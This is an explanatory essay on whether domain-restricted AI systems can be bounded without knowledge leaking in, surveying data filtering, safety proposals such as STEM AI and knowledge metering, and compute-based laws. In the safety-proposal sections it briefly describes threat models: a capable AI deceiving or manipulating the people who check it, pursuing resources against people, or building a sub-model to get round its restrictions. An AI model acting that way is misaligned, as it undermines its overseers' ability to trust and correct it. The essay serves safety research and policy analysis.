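# Can the subject boundaries of domain-restricted AI systems be drawn without leakage?

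## What does it mean to limit an AI system to a subject, and what counts as leakage?

An AI system is domain-restricted when its developers deliberately limit its knowledge or actions to certain subjects. They may confine it to one subject, such as chemistry, or exclude one subject, such as the making of weapons, from an otherwise general system. In both cases that subject is the domain, and the domain boundary is the rule for deciding which knowledge, data, questions or answers belong to it. Leakage is excluded knowledge or ability that ends up in the system despite the boundary.

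Restricting an AI system to one subject goes against the field's move towards general systems. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that the most competent systems in any one subject are now general systems that are fairly competent in all of them. The model that writes the best code also knows Roman history and home cooking. They still see reasons to want a small specialised model. It wastes less, and it may be safer, since it would have fewer dangerous abilities and might be easier to understand and verify. Several safety proposals and some laws rest on similar hopes. They assume that someone can say where a subject ends, and that a system can work within that boundary without knowledge or abilities from outside it.

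### Allow-lists and block-lists

An allow-list admits only one subject, while a block-list admits everything except one. They fail in different ways because only the block-list admits, by default, material nobody thought about.

An allow-list keeps out anything its designers didn't foresee, so if they forget something the subject needs, the system gets worse at its job. Designers of a block-list have the opposite problem, because material they didn't foresee gets in. They have to recognise the banned subject wherever it turns up and however it is worded, and they also have to worry about what a capable system could piece together from the enormous amount of material that isn't blocked.

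### Ontologies and language models

The most explicit way to set out what a domain contains is an ontology, which in engineering means a formal vocabulary that a computer can reason over. Gruber (2008), in *Ontology (Definition)*, lists the usual ingredients as classes, attributes and relationships, together with constraints on using them consistently. One example is ChEBI, a database and ontology of chemical compounds that matter to living things. Malik, Arsalan and colleagues (2025), in *ChEBI*, note that aspirin is also called acetylsalicylic acid, 2-(acetyloxy)benzoic acid and many other names, so ChEBI gives each distinct molecular structure a single identifier. Entries are linked by a few relations. *ChEBI in 2016* explains that "is a" places a compound in a class, "has part" links a salt to its components, and "has role" links a compound to what it does in a biological or chemical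 system or what people use it for. *Chemical Entity Normalization for Successful Translational Development* gives the example of the cholesterol drug simvastatin, which "has role" prodrug, meaning a compound that the body converts into the active drug. Because the relations have fixed meanings, a computer can infer facts that nobody entered. For example, if A is a B and every B is a C, it can infer that A is a C. ChEBI also has its own domain boundary, which generally excludes large molecules such as proteins and nucleic acids.

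A language model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text, without anyone entering them. Its developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a network to assign a probability to every possible next token. At each position the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is therefore near zero when that probability was high and large when it was low. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss. This long first phase of training is called pretraining, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran it on 500 billion tokens. If a model can finish a sentence about how aspirin reduces fever, it is because storing something about aspirin lowered the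 loss on some of the training text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that pretraining gives models abilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that later training only draws them out in a form people can use.

Gruber states that a program can exchange statements in an ontology's vocabulary without storing its own knowledge in those terms. An ontology can therefore define which statements belong to chemistry, but it doesn't show what the language model producing those statements has learned.

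### Four places to apply a boundary

Developers can apply a boundary to the training data. Rathi and Radford did this with a block-list for medicine. They withheld the medical parts of a large collection of educational web text and trained models on the rest. They wanted a model that knew no medicine (the forget domain) but still knew biology and everything else (the retain domain). Medical content was spread thinly over most of the collection, and only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens.

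They can also wait until the model exists and work on its internal representations, the patterns of numbers in which the network stores what it has learned. They try to find the parts that serve the unwanted subject and remove or scramble them. This would be easy if each subject had its own parts. Michaud and colleagues tried to reduce a general model to Python programming by deleting the neurons that mattered least to Python. After a moderate amount of retraining, the result was no better than if they had deleted neurons at random, so their method did not isolate a separate set of "Python" neurons.

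A boundary on questions and answers controls what goes into and comes out of the model without changing the model's knowledge. Customer-support bots are the obvious use, since they often run on a general model that a determined user could prompt to discuss anything. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes guaranteeing an upper limit on the probability that such a system gives an answer from outside its domain, even when someone is trying to provoke one.

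Finally, lawmakers can write the boundary into the legal definition of a class of systems. They would then have to classify whole systems, perhaps by purpose, which is an awkward way to divide them. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which standardises chemical terms, uses purpose to separate two neighbouring fields. Its entry *chemical biology* defines that field as the application of chemistry to the study of molecular events in living systems, whereas medicinal chemistry designs and optimises compounds for specific molecular targets. A statute on "AI for medicinal chemistry" could treat the same software differently depending on which department bought it.

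### Three kinds of leakage

Suppose a company builds an assistant restricted to drug chemistry. Its allow-list covers the structures of drugs, how to make them, how they react and what they bind to. It excludes human physiology and the causes of disease.

Leakage by misclassification occurs when material lands on the wrong side of the boundary because the boundary is vague or the sorting is imperfect. For example, the company may have to sort a toxicology paper on paracetamol overdose. The paper describes how the liver turns the drug into a reactive by-product, which is chemistry, and how the by-product kills liver cells, which is pathology. Including the paper lets in some pathology, but excluding it means the assistant misses a reaction that any drug chemist ought to know.

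Official definitions do little to resolve the vagueness. IUPAC's entry *medicine* (2025) reads "any drug or remedy", with a note that the definition depends on usage and that willow bark or honey may qualify. A developer can instead lay down a rule. Rathi and Radford based theirs mostly on the topics in three sets of medical test questions. It counts human physiology and neurology as medicine but excludes psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy. This settles many cases by stipulation, though a paper on how antidepressants act on the brain could presumably still be classified either way.

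Sorting errors are a separate problem, and they remain even with a good rule. To keep text bearing on biological weapons out of a model, O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the documents in their final training phase. A second classifier then checked the flagged documents and marked only about 5% of the total for removal, so by its standard nearly half of the flagged documents were false alarms. Filtering can also miss unwanted text inside correctly sorted documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from stray French phrases in them.

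Suppose a user asks the assistant what the asthma drug salbutamol does. The drug's structure is on the allow-list, but most of the answer is physiology: salbutamol activates a receptor on the muscle around the airways, the muscle relaxes, and the patient breathes more easily. Chemists can't define their terms without physiology either. *Glossary of terms used in medicinal chemistry* (Wermuth, Ganellin and colleagues, 1998) defines a drug by its use against disease or on physiological functions. It defines an agonist, such as salbutamol, by the response it initiates at a receptor, with muscle contraction and relaxation among the examples, and describes the whole field as "also involving aspects of biological, medical and pharmaceutical sciences". So the company lets some physiology in. This is leakage by dependence, which happens when the system cannot handle its domain without outside knowledge.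 A better classifier won't prevent it, because nothing was misclassified.

Dependence can also come from the way networks learn. In an artificial task that Michaud and colleagues designed, networks couldn't learn a hard narrow skill in a reasonable time unless their training also covered the simpler skills it was built from. The team calls the task fairly contrived and says narrow training works fine in many domains. For example, self-driving cars can be trained without first learning from a large body of text.

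Leakage by inference can occur without a mistake or a concession, because excluded knowledge can follow from material that belongs inside the boundary. The assistant's files describe three drugs, among others. Levodopa turns into dopamine in the body, selegiline blocks an enzyme that breaks dopamine down, and ropinirole binds to the same receptors as dopamine. Each file is labeled "used in Parkinson's disease", and none mentions what causes the disease. Anyone who reads all three will guess, correctly, that these patients are short of dopamine. Such guesses can be wrong. For example, aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin does not cause them.

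Something similar happens in trained models. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) trained small models on chess games in which nobody ever gives check, then tested them on positions where the king was in check. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the human player's move first in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. The check-free models were much worse at telling which replies were legal. In one test, each pair of positions offered the same two moves, but the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other. The check-free models preferred the legal move in both positions 65 to 78% of the time, compared with 93 to 97% for the ordinary models. So they had learned much of the skill of answering check from the rest of chess, but not all of it.

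### Crisp boundaries and closed domains

A boundary is crisp if every item is clearly in or clearly out. A domain is closed if handling it requires nothing from outside. Either property can hold without the other, though people easily confuse them because an ideal subject would have both.

Suppose the company gives up on defining drug chemistry and restricts its assistant to a fixed list, the 61,961 entries that ChEBI's curators had fully checked as of late 2025. The boundary is exact, since every compound is either on the list or not. But the domain still isn't closed, because many drugs act on proteins, which ChEBI mostly leaves out, and the assistant can't explain how they work from the list alone.

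The reverse case is a program that plays simple board games. The domain is closed, because each game has complete rules and the program needs nothing from outside the collection to play any of them. But it is unclear which games count as simple. Noughts and crosses surely does and chess surely doesn't, but reasonable people could disagree about backgammon.

A crisp boundary removes one cause of misclassification, and a closed domain removes the need for outside knowledge, but neither prevents a model from inferring what was left out. Chess is about as crisp and closed as a domain gets. Marosi and Antal trained models on games without checks, and confirmed by replaying the games through a chess program that no position had a king in check. The models still learned a good part of how to answer a check.

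### How much leakage is too much

"Without leakage" can mean that nothing gets through, or that little enough gets through for a given purpose. Whether anyone can draw such a boundary depends heavily on which meaning they intend.

In *epistemic exclusion*, a short entry on AI systems that would avoid modelling some part of reality, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how hard it is to prevent leakage entirely. He considers an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except what is in your basement. Most facts are linked to many others, so a system pushed towards accuracy everywhere else would probably develop something that functioned as a model of the basement. Similarly, a mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime would have to avoid casting out nines (the digits of 333 add up to 9, so 9 divides it) and could not safely multiply 3 by 111. To keep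 one fact out completely, one has to keep removing whatever implies it.

Yudkowsky also grants that most practical reasons for excluding a subject don't require perfect exclusion. Emde and colleagues offer a guarantee of this weaker kind, which caps the probability of an out-of-domain answer but doesn't rule one out. Someone still has to decide how much leakage is acceptable, and that depends on why the subject was excluded. If the company only wanted to keep its assistant from giving medical advice, a correct guess about dopamine does no harm. But that guess may be exactly what the boundary was meant to prevent if the company wanted to stop anyone from learning how to damage a nervous system from the assistant.

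## Which safety proposals and laws rely on a boundary between subjects?

Safety researchers who want to restrict an AI system by subject mostly want to keep out human psychology. They worry that a system that understands people well could deceive or manipulate them, including the people who check its work. Lawmakers, by contrast, want to regulate powerful general systems without burdening software that transcribes speech or forecasts the weather, so they need a way to tell general systems from narrow ones.

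### Science without people

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a scheme called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would also use transparency tools to inspect the inside of the network and check that its computations don't involve anything else.

The main attraction of STEM AI is that a model without detailed knowledge of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking us. Hubinger also suggests that a network which models agents, such as people, is more likely to start behaving like an agent itself. He doesn't expect training on science to produce good behaviour by itself. He thinks the best possible STEM AI would probably be dangerous, because almost any goal gives a very capable system reasons to pursue further goals, such as gaining resources, that put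 it in conflict with people. He hopes that a system which never considers the world outside its sandbox won't pursue those further goals.

Even in a perfect sandbox, a model that considers only permitted things could build a second model that considers forbidden ones. Hubinger sees two ways to prevent this. Developers could try to keep the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or make sure that any such search considers only the current answer and ignores that answer's later consequences. He thinks both would be easier in a model without knowledge of people.

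Hubinger draws the boundary by choosing the training problems and doesn't list which sciences count. His examples of useful work, protein folding and nanotechnology, are easy cases. But science also includes neuroscience and epidemiology, and a word problem in a mathematics textbook may be about a salesman's commission. The word "abstract" presumably rules out most of this material, but someone would then have to turn a scientific literature written by and for people into abstract problems.

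Leakage would be a serious problem here because the safety argument depends on the model not understanding human behaviour. A STEM AI that gained a working understanding of it would be like any other powerful AI, except that its developers would wrongly believe it couldn't deceive them.

Hubinger himself objects that STEM AI can't help with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Every other approach on his list could contribute to that work, but STEM AI is safe only insofar as it doesn't think about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. It might therefore speed up technology, including the development of more dangerous AI, without making that AI more likely to be aligned. He wonders whether developers could use it for helpful applications such as whole-brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, though he is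 unsure this would work. Whole-brain emulation seems only to move the problem, since a system that can simulate a human brain has a model of a human.

He also left open whether training on STEM problems could keep up with other approaches. General systems now lead in every subject, so a developer who chose STEM AI today would start behind them.

Yudkowsky's epistemic exclusion is a broader version of the same idea. Developers could let the AI keep a crude model of the excluded part of reality, and ideally it wouldn't remove that limit if it could rewrite itself. For example, an AI could deal with people using only a deliberately simple model of their behaviour. This would make it harder for the AI to manipulate its programmers. It would also guard against the risk that the AI might simulate people in such detail that the simulations could suffer.

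His basement example shows that a clear boundary isn't enough, since the basement has walls but evidence about its contents still gets out through things like the electricity bill. He would accept a good-enough exclusion, which for an AI that deals with people might mean letting it predict them about as well as a casual acquaintance could.

### Erasing what lies outside

Adversarial censoring is one candidate method for getting an exclusion of this kind. Developers attach a second network, the adversary, to the main network's internal representations and train it to extract the forbidden information. If the forbidden subject is psychology, the adversary might try to predict how a conversation between two people will continue. Meanwhile, the developers train the main network to do its own task and make the adversary fail. In symbols, the adversary minimises its error *L*<sub>adv</sub>, while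 the main network minimises

*L*<sub>task</sub> − λ*L*<sub>adv</sub>

where *L*<sub>task</sub> is the error on the permitted task and λ sets how much erasure matters relative to doing the task well. Because of the minus sign, the main network improves its score by storing what it knows in a form from which the adversary can recover less.

Complete erasure could easily make the main network bad at its job, so the proposal has developers first choose a simple model of the outside world that they already consider safe, then erase only the information that goes beyond it. One way to write this is to replace *L*<sub>adv</sub> in the formula with the smaller of *L*<sub>adv</sub> and *L*<sub>base</sub>, the error of the simple model. Once the adversary does no better than the simple model, training no longer rewards further erasure.

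The suggested uses include playing text adventure games without understanding people any better than a basic language model does, doing chemistry in a closed box with only a rough idea of the world outside it, and tuning a social network's news feed without learning human psychology. The last is hard to believe, because predicting what people will click on is a form of psychology.

Critics replied that the adversary needs a very specific definition of what lies outside the domain. An adversary that predicts conversations can remove knowledge that helps predict conversations, but it may leave the network's knowledge of how people vote or what frightens them intact. Training will favour whichever solution works best without triggering that adversary. The critics saw no good way to censor everything outside a domain at once. They also doubted that the method would hold for extremely capable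 systems, because it makes learning about the outside less rewarding without making it useless. A system doing engineering in a box would still gain a lot from learning about whatever is next to the box.

One reply was to replace the block-list with an allow-list. Developers would censor everything the network knows except what bears on the permitted subject. They would then have to represent that subject with a set of data, which might define it more broadly or narrowly than they intended, and they might not discover this until afterwards.

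The same discussion produced a test for leakage by inference. A translation system trained on language pairs A–B and B–C can sometimes translate between A and C without having seen that pair. Developers could try to suppress translation from A to C, then check whether translation from C to A also disappears. The excluded ability in this test is easy to define and measure, which is rarely true of a subject like psychology. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 studied the same problem by filtering the training data.

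### Controlling what a system gets to know

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposes starting with a system that knows almost nothing and giving it only the knowledge it needs. He assumes that AI can improve itself rapidly, that nobody understands how it works inside, and that commercial pressure ensures people will use it anyway.

In his first step, distillation, developers instruct the AI to produce the smallest possible system, measured by minimum description length (MDL), that can still learn anything. Facts take up room and a good learner can acquire them again, so the smaller system should lose them. His clearest example is vocabulary. Babies learn languages without starting from any words, and no system, however intelligent, could guess the contents of a dictionary it hasn't seen.

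Developers then teach copies of this empty learner from separate, audited curricula. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. One copy might learn to prove theorems and another to design computers. Developers can reset a specialist to the same saved state before every task so that it doesn't accumulate knowledge as it works.

The reason for restricting a system's knowledge is that it can't form a detailed plan for acting on the outside world if it knows nothing about that world. Leakage would supply that knowledge, and a system that gained broad knowledge of the world could end up with long-range goals and effective means of pursuing them, which Drexler wants to avoid.

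He divides subjects using Wikipedia's outline of academic disciplines, but he also draws a more principled distinction between formal and contingent knowledge. An empty learner will have to keep some of the formal sciences, such as mathematics and logic, because learning depends on them. Most knowledge in other fields is contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise. The facts of chemistry depend on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron, and the facts of history on what people happened to do. A system can't work out contingent facts by thought alone, so controlling its inputs should control what it knows.

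The difficulty is that inputs can carry information about other subjects. Drexler thinks the limits on what can be inferred will sometimes be clear, but that with samples of everyday knowledge they may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". Tasks can also reveal facts about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. One of his examples is a specialist in hypersonic aircraft, and he suggests that leaving out language, politics and geophysics needn't always be difficult. Yet an aircraft designer has to know how the density and temperature of the air change with altitude, which are facts about the Earth, so there is leakage by dependence even in a case chosen to look easy.

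Narrow specialists can solve only parts of problems, so Drexler would connect them. In his engineering system, one component discusses the design with the user in ordinary language and diagrams. Another turns the request into a formal physical description, and the components that do the engineering receive only that description. He acknowledges that people could also combine safe specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities. He also says that circuit design and strategic planning both involve working out means to ends and lie on one continuum. If he is right, even a clean boundary around electronics would not separate safe reasoning from dangerous reasoning.

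Drexler wrote before large language models arrived. These models get much of their ability to learn new tasks from the same text they learn about the world from, which makes it harder to picture a highly capable learner that has no knowledge of the world.

Bounded AI, a 2025 proposal, also relies on specialist systems but sets weaker requirements. Its proponents want systems capable enough in some domain to deliver much of the benefit people hope for from superintelligence, but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe. They would limit what the system can affect inside its domain and, more strictly, outside it. Where they can't be confident of those limits, they want operators to be able to notice trouble and stop the system in time. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, already fits this description. The proponents also think a model for drug research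 could do without the knowledge of politics and society that would help it manipulate people.

Their boundary applies to a whole deployed system, including its filters and human supervisors. A leak into the model is therefore less serious than it would be for STEM AI, as long as another part of the system catches it. But that protection depends on the model being too weak to get around the filters, so enough leakage would defeat it as well.

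The proponents accept that the approach won't work for some subjects. In medical research and psychotherapy, the abilities that help people are hard to separate from those that harm them, so a boundary around the subject would include both. They also rule out automating alignment research as a whole, because nobody understands that domain well enough to set safe limits, though parts of it might be suitable. For high-risk applications, they suggest that governments could require developers to submit a specification with an ontology of the domain and its boundary. They list how to reliably limit a system's abilities as an open question.

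### Regulating general systems

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes restricting AI without excluding any subject. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from systems that are at once very autonomous, meaning that they can act without supervision, very general, meaning that they can take on many kinds of task, and very intelligent, meaning that they do mental work well. Many systems lack at least one of these properties. For example, a program that plays superhuman Go has little generality. A chatbot that needs constant supervision may be general and competent but has little autonomy. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computation used to train and run AI, and to hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Governments would shield developers of more limited systems from that liability.

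Applying this definition means deciding how broad a system can be before it counts as general, rather than where chemistry ends. If an autonomous specialized system picked up enough outside knowledge to count as general, it would belong in the most dangerous class while its developer was still subject to the lighter rules. Aguirre also expects people to combine tools into more sophisticated systems under human oversight, which raises Drexler's worry again about what the combination can do.

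The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with explicit exemptions for narrow systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets its training limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP. They would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the treaty would ban training above that. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same figures. The treaty is only a proposal, and MIRI says the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

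Under the draft, a new international body could exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the ban's threshold. The draft restricts research but encourages work on specific applications, including drug discovery and climate modelling, if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Officials would settle disputed cases. The head of the new body would decide which activities were safe, subject to a veto by the United States or China, and a research division would answer questions about what the restrictions cover.

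Suppose a company gets permission to train an enormous medical model. If medicine turns out to need broad knowledge of language, people and the rest of science, the exemption could produce a general system larger than anyone else is allowed to build. The drafters consider a single superintelligence anywhere a threat to everyone, so for them a leak of this kind could hardly be more serious. They do require oversight of exempt training, which might detect the leak.

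They would rather have limited what systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas inspectors can measure computation. But this measure goes out of date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in a 2026 conference version of the agreement, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, barely enough to require monitoring. This is a large part of why they want to restrict research as well.

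### The European test of generality

The European Union has a similar distinction in force in its AI Act, which defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A company can't easily check its model against that definition. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, doesn't consider it feasible to list the relevant tasks and abilities precisely.

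The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a test based on computation and output. A model presumably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure to match the computation typically used to train a model with a billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so such a model reaches 10²³ FLOP after roughly 17 trillion tokens. The guidelines give language special treatment because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

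Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the Commission first proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure to 10²³ because its examples below that level were research models from universities and nonprofits, which it didn't think the law should cover, a reason that had little to do with how general the models were.

The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions in both directions. Most of its examples of models too narrow to count used 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. They include models that only transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or simulate the weather. The chess and weather models fail the output test if they can't produce language or images. The transcription model passes both tests, since it produces text, but the Commission still excludes it if transcription is all it does well, so a company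 that has calculated its model's computation must still judge how many different things the model can do.

None of the examples is a language model for a single subject. A model trained only on chemistry papers might answer questions, summarise articles, translate them and write laboratory software. Because it would perform many tasks but know only one subject, its developer could argue either that it is general-purpose or that it isn't. In Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers object that "significant generality" remains undefined, and suspect that the vagueness is deliberate, to leave room for changes in the technology.

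Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes in its *General FAQ* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to set later deadlines for high-risk systems, add some prohibitions and clarify several points of scope, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

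### The American clause on biological data

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 came closer to singling out a subject. It required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Sequence data means strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. Officials feared that models trained on it might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

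A computer can recognise sequence data fairly easily, so this boundary is much clearer than one around "biology" or "biological weapons". But it matches the danger only loosely. A model trained on crop genomes would have counted, while one trained on virology papers and laboratory manuals would not, because those are ordinary text. The word "primarily" created another gap. If it means more than half, a developer could have raised the reporting threshold a thousandfold by mixing in enough other data, while still training the model on every sequence.

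### What each boundary has to do

Four hypothetical models show how differently these legal tests sort the same systems.

| Model | MIRI's draft agreement | EU guidelines of 2025 | US order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | General-purpose | No report |
| Weather model, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned without an exemption | Too narrow | No report |
| DNA model that outputs only sequences, 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Probably outside the test | Report required |
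| Chemistry-only language model, 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Meets the test, but arguably too narrow | No report |

All three sets of rules need a crisp boundary, because a company has to know in advance whether the law applies to it. The domain doesn't have to be closed, since a regulator can exempt a weather model even if it also needs some chemistry.

STEM AI and knowledge metering have nearly the opposite requirements. Their designers can tolerate a vague boundary if they leave out anything doubtful and accept a less capable system. But both proposals need the subject to be closed, or nearly so, meaning that a model can work in it without learning about other subjects. Defining science more precisely won't help if a model can't do useful science without learning about people.

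Epistemic exclusion and adversarial censoring require a precise definition of the forbidden subject, because developers have to specify what to erase. The permitted knowledge must also not imply the forbidden knowledge, which a closed domain doesn't guarantee by itself. Both requirements are somewhat looser if the system may have a crude model of the forbidden subject. Bounded AI can tolerate a less precise definition and more leakage, as long as operators can still interrupt the system.

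Rules based on computation, data type or output format have clear boundaries because they measure something other than the subject. The amount of computation roughly indicates the size of a training run, and the type of data or output indicates the form of the information, but neither shows what the model learned. A developer can comply with a limit on computation and still produce a small model trained on the subject that lawmakers were worried about.

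## Does the world come divided into subjects?

Lawmakers have no direct test for a subject, so they count computations or look at the type of data. They might have one if the world itself came divided into subjects. Someone could then discover the boundary of chemistry rather than invent it, much as chemists discovered what separates gold from mercury. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether the world comes divided into kinds of thing, but an answer about kinds may not also be an answer about subjects.

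### Cutting at the joints

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that classification should divide things at their natural joints, not hack through the bone as a bad butcher does. One example of a bad cut in Plato's *Statesman* is dividing humanity into Greeks and barbarians, because the barbarians are many peoples with little in common except not being Greek. Another is dividing the numbers into ten thousand and all the rest. It is always clear which side of that line a number falls on, so a boundary can be perfectly sharp without being a natural joint.

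Philosophers now call a grouping that follows the joints a natural kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), such a grouping reflects the structure of the natural world and not what people want or do. John Stuart Mill proposed a test in *A System of Logic* (1843). White things have nothing in common except whiteness and whatever follows from it, so we learn little about swans by examining a white shirt. But samples of sulphur share so many properties that chemists have never finished discovering them. Kinds are useful because whatever a chemist learns from one sample will probably hold for the next. Mill's test is less help with borderline cases, because it measures how much there is to learn about a group, not whether a specimen at its edge belongs to it.

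### Elements and species

Saul Kripke, in his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), argued that natural kinds have essences, underlying properties that make something a member of its kind whether or not anyone knows about them. People talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about protons, but they were still talking about the element whose atoms have 79 protons. Iron pyrites looks like gold but isn't gold. Putnam imagined a distant planet where the lakes are filled with a liquid that quenches thirst as water does but has a different chemical composition. He held that this liquid isn't water, even though a visitor couldn't tell by drinking it.

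Essentialism works best for the chemical elements. Protons come in whole numbers, so no atom lies partway between gold, with 79, and mercury, with 80. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* counts even laboratory-made elements as candidate natural kinds. To an essentialist, an apparent borderline case is usually a mixture or something nobody has analysed properly. Jewellers may argue over whether a 14-carat ring, which is about 58% gold by weight, is a gold ring, but each atom in it is either gold or not.

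Species fit this picture badly because their members vary and their typical features change as they evolve. Richard Boyd proposed that species are homeostatic property clusters, which are kinds whose members tend to share a set of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. No single property is required, so a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. Tigers typically have stripes, four legs and a taste for deer, and these features occur together because tigers descend from common ancestors and breed with one another.

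Boyd accepted that kinds like this have vague edges. Polar bears and brown bears occasionally mate in the wild and can have fertile offspring, so there may be no fact about which species those offspring belong to. He also argued that for some kinds, any definition precise enough to remove the vagueness would describe the world less well. Someone who needs a crisp boundary around such a kind can draw one, but it won't match a boundary in nature.

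### Onions, fleas and quarks

In *Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa* (1981) and later in *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré defended what he called promiscuous realism, the view that there are many ways to sort living things, that each can pick out real similarities, and that none is the single correct one. Cooks group onions and garlic with other things that flavour a stew, while botanists at the time put them in the lily family with tulips. Foresters and carpenters call both western red cedar and cedar of Lebanon "cedar", though botanists place the first in the cypress family and the second in the pine family. Both trees have scented wood that resists rot, which is what matters to a carpenter, so the carpenter isn't making a botanical mistake by grouping them. On Dupré's view, whether a doubtful tree counts as a cedar depends on who is classifying it and for what purpose.

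This seems to make natural kinds very easy to come by, since almost any purpose could generate some. One answer is that most classifications fail however much people want them to work. Magnus, a philosopher of science, emphasises that the objects and phenomena themselves limit which categories will bring scientific success.

Scientists' own categories also overlap. *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories* (Khalidi, 1998) gives a simple example. Fleas are both insects and parasites, tapeworms are parasites but not insects, and Khalidi classes flies as insects but not parasites. This is a counterexample to a traditional view that natural kinds form a hierarchy, in which two kinds can share members only if one contains the other. Similarly, "liquid" cuts across the periodic table, and "acid" cuts across the division between organic and inorganic compounds.

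Ian Hacking tried to save the hierarchy by restricting it to Mill's kinds. "Poison" overlaps with other categories, but poisons have little in common except that they can kill people, so Hacking could set it aside. Khalidi replies that "parasite" passes Mill's test. Parasitologists discovered, for example, that particular triggers start each stage of a parasite's development, which was not part of the word's original meaning. He thinks zoology and parasitology coexist because they serve different interests. Zoologists classify organisms by descent, while parasitologists are more interested in how organisms live with one another now. Whatever interest a category serves, it must still help people explain and predict things.

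Cross-cutting categories cause trouble even when none of them is vague. A flea is fully an insect and fully a parasite, and defining either word more precisely won't change that. The paper on paracetamol overdose likewise belongs to both chemistry and pathology, so a developer who sharpens the definitions of those subjects will still have to decide what to do with it.

Magnus (2018), in *How to be a Realist about Natural Kinds*, defines natural kinds relative to a line of enquiry. He replaces the statement "*K* is a natural kind" with "*K* is a natural kind for domain *D*", where *D* is roughly the set of objects and phenomena that scientists are investigating. Ecologists need the category "predator", even though the same animal may be a predator in one environment and not in another. Particle physicists need the category "top quark", and neither category is useful in the other science.

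*Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Magnus's strict definition of a natural kind from his 2012 book. A category is a natural kind for a domain if a taxonomy that includes it allows scientists to explain and predict successfully in that domain, and any taxonomy that leaves it out does not. The second condition excludes categories that scientists use only for convenience and could easily swap for others.

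On this view, the answer in a doubtful case depends on whether scientists need the distinction. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. A chemist studying how carbon burns can usually treat them as the same stuff, but an archaeologist dating a bone has to tell them apart. Magnus thinks elements and isotopes are both natural kinds for chemistry, so nobody has to choose between them.

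Laura Franklin-Hall argues against realists that scientists' interests influence which categories they use, so it would be remarkable luck if those categories matched natural kinds that don't depend on us at all. Magnus replies that scientists with different interests investigate different domains and find different facts there. Two people looking around their own houses will find different rooms, but that doesn't make the rooms subjective.

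Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, is less willing to call this sort of position realism. He agrees that human interests deserve a central place in an account of kinds, but thinks such an account fits conventionalism, the view that people create the categories, rather than traditional realism. Biomedical ontology builders have had a similar argument. Because both philosophers let interests help decide which categories count, the first question about a boundary is what it is for, and someone drawing one can probably leave the dispute unresolved.

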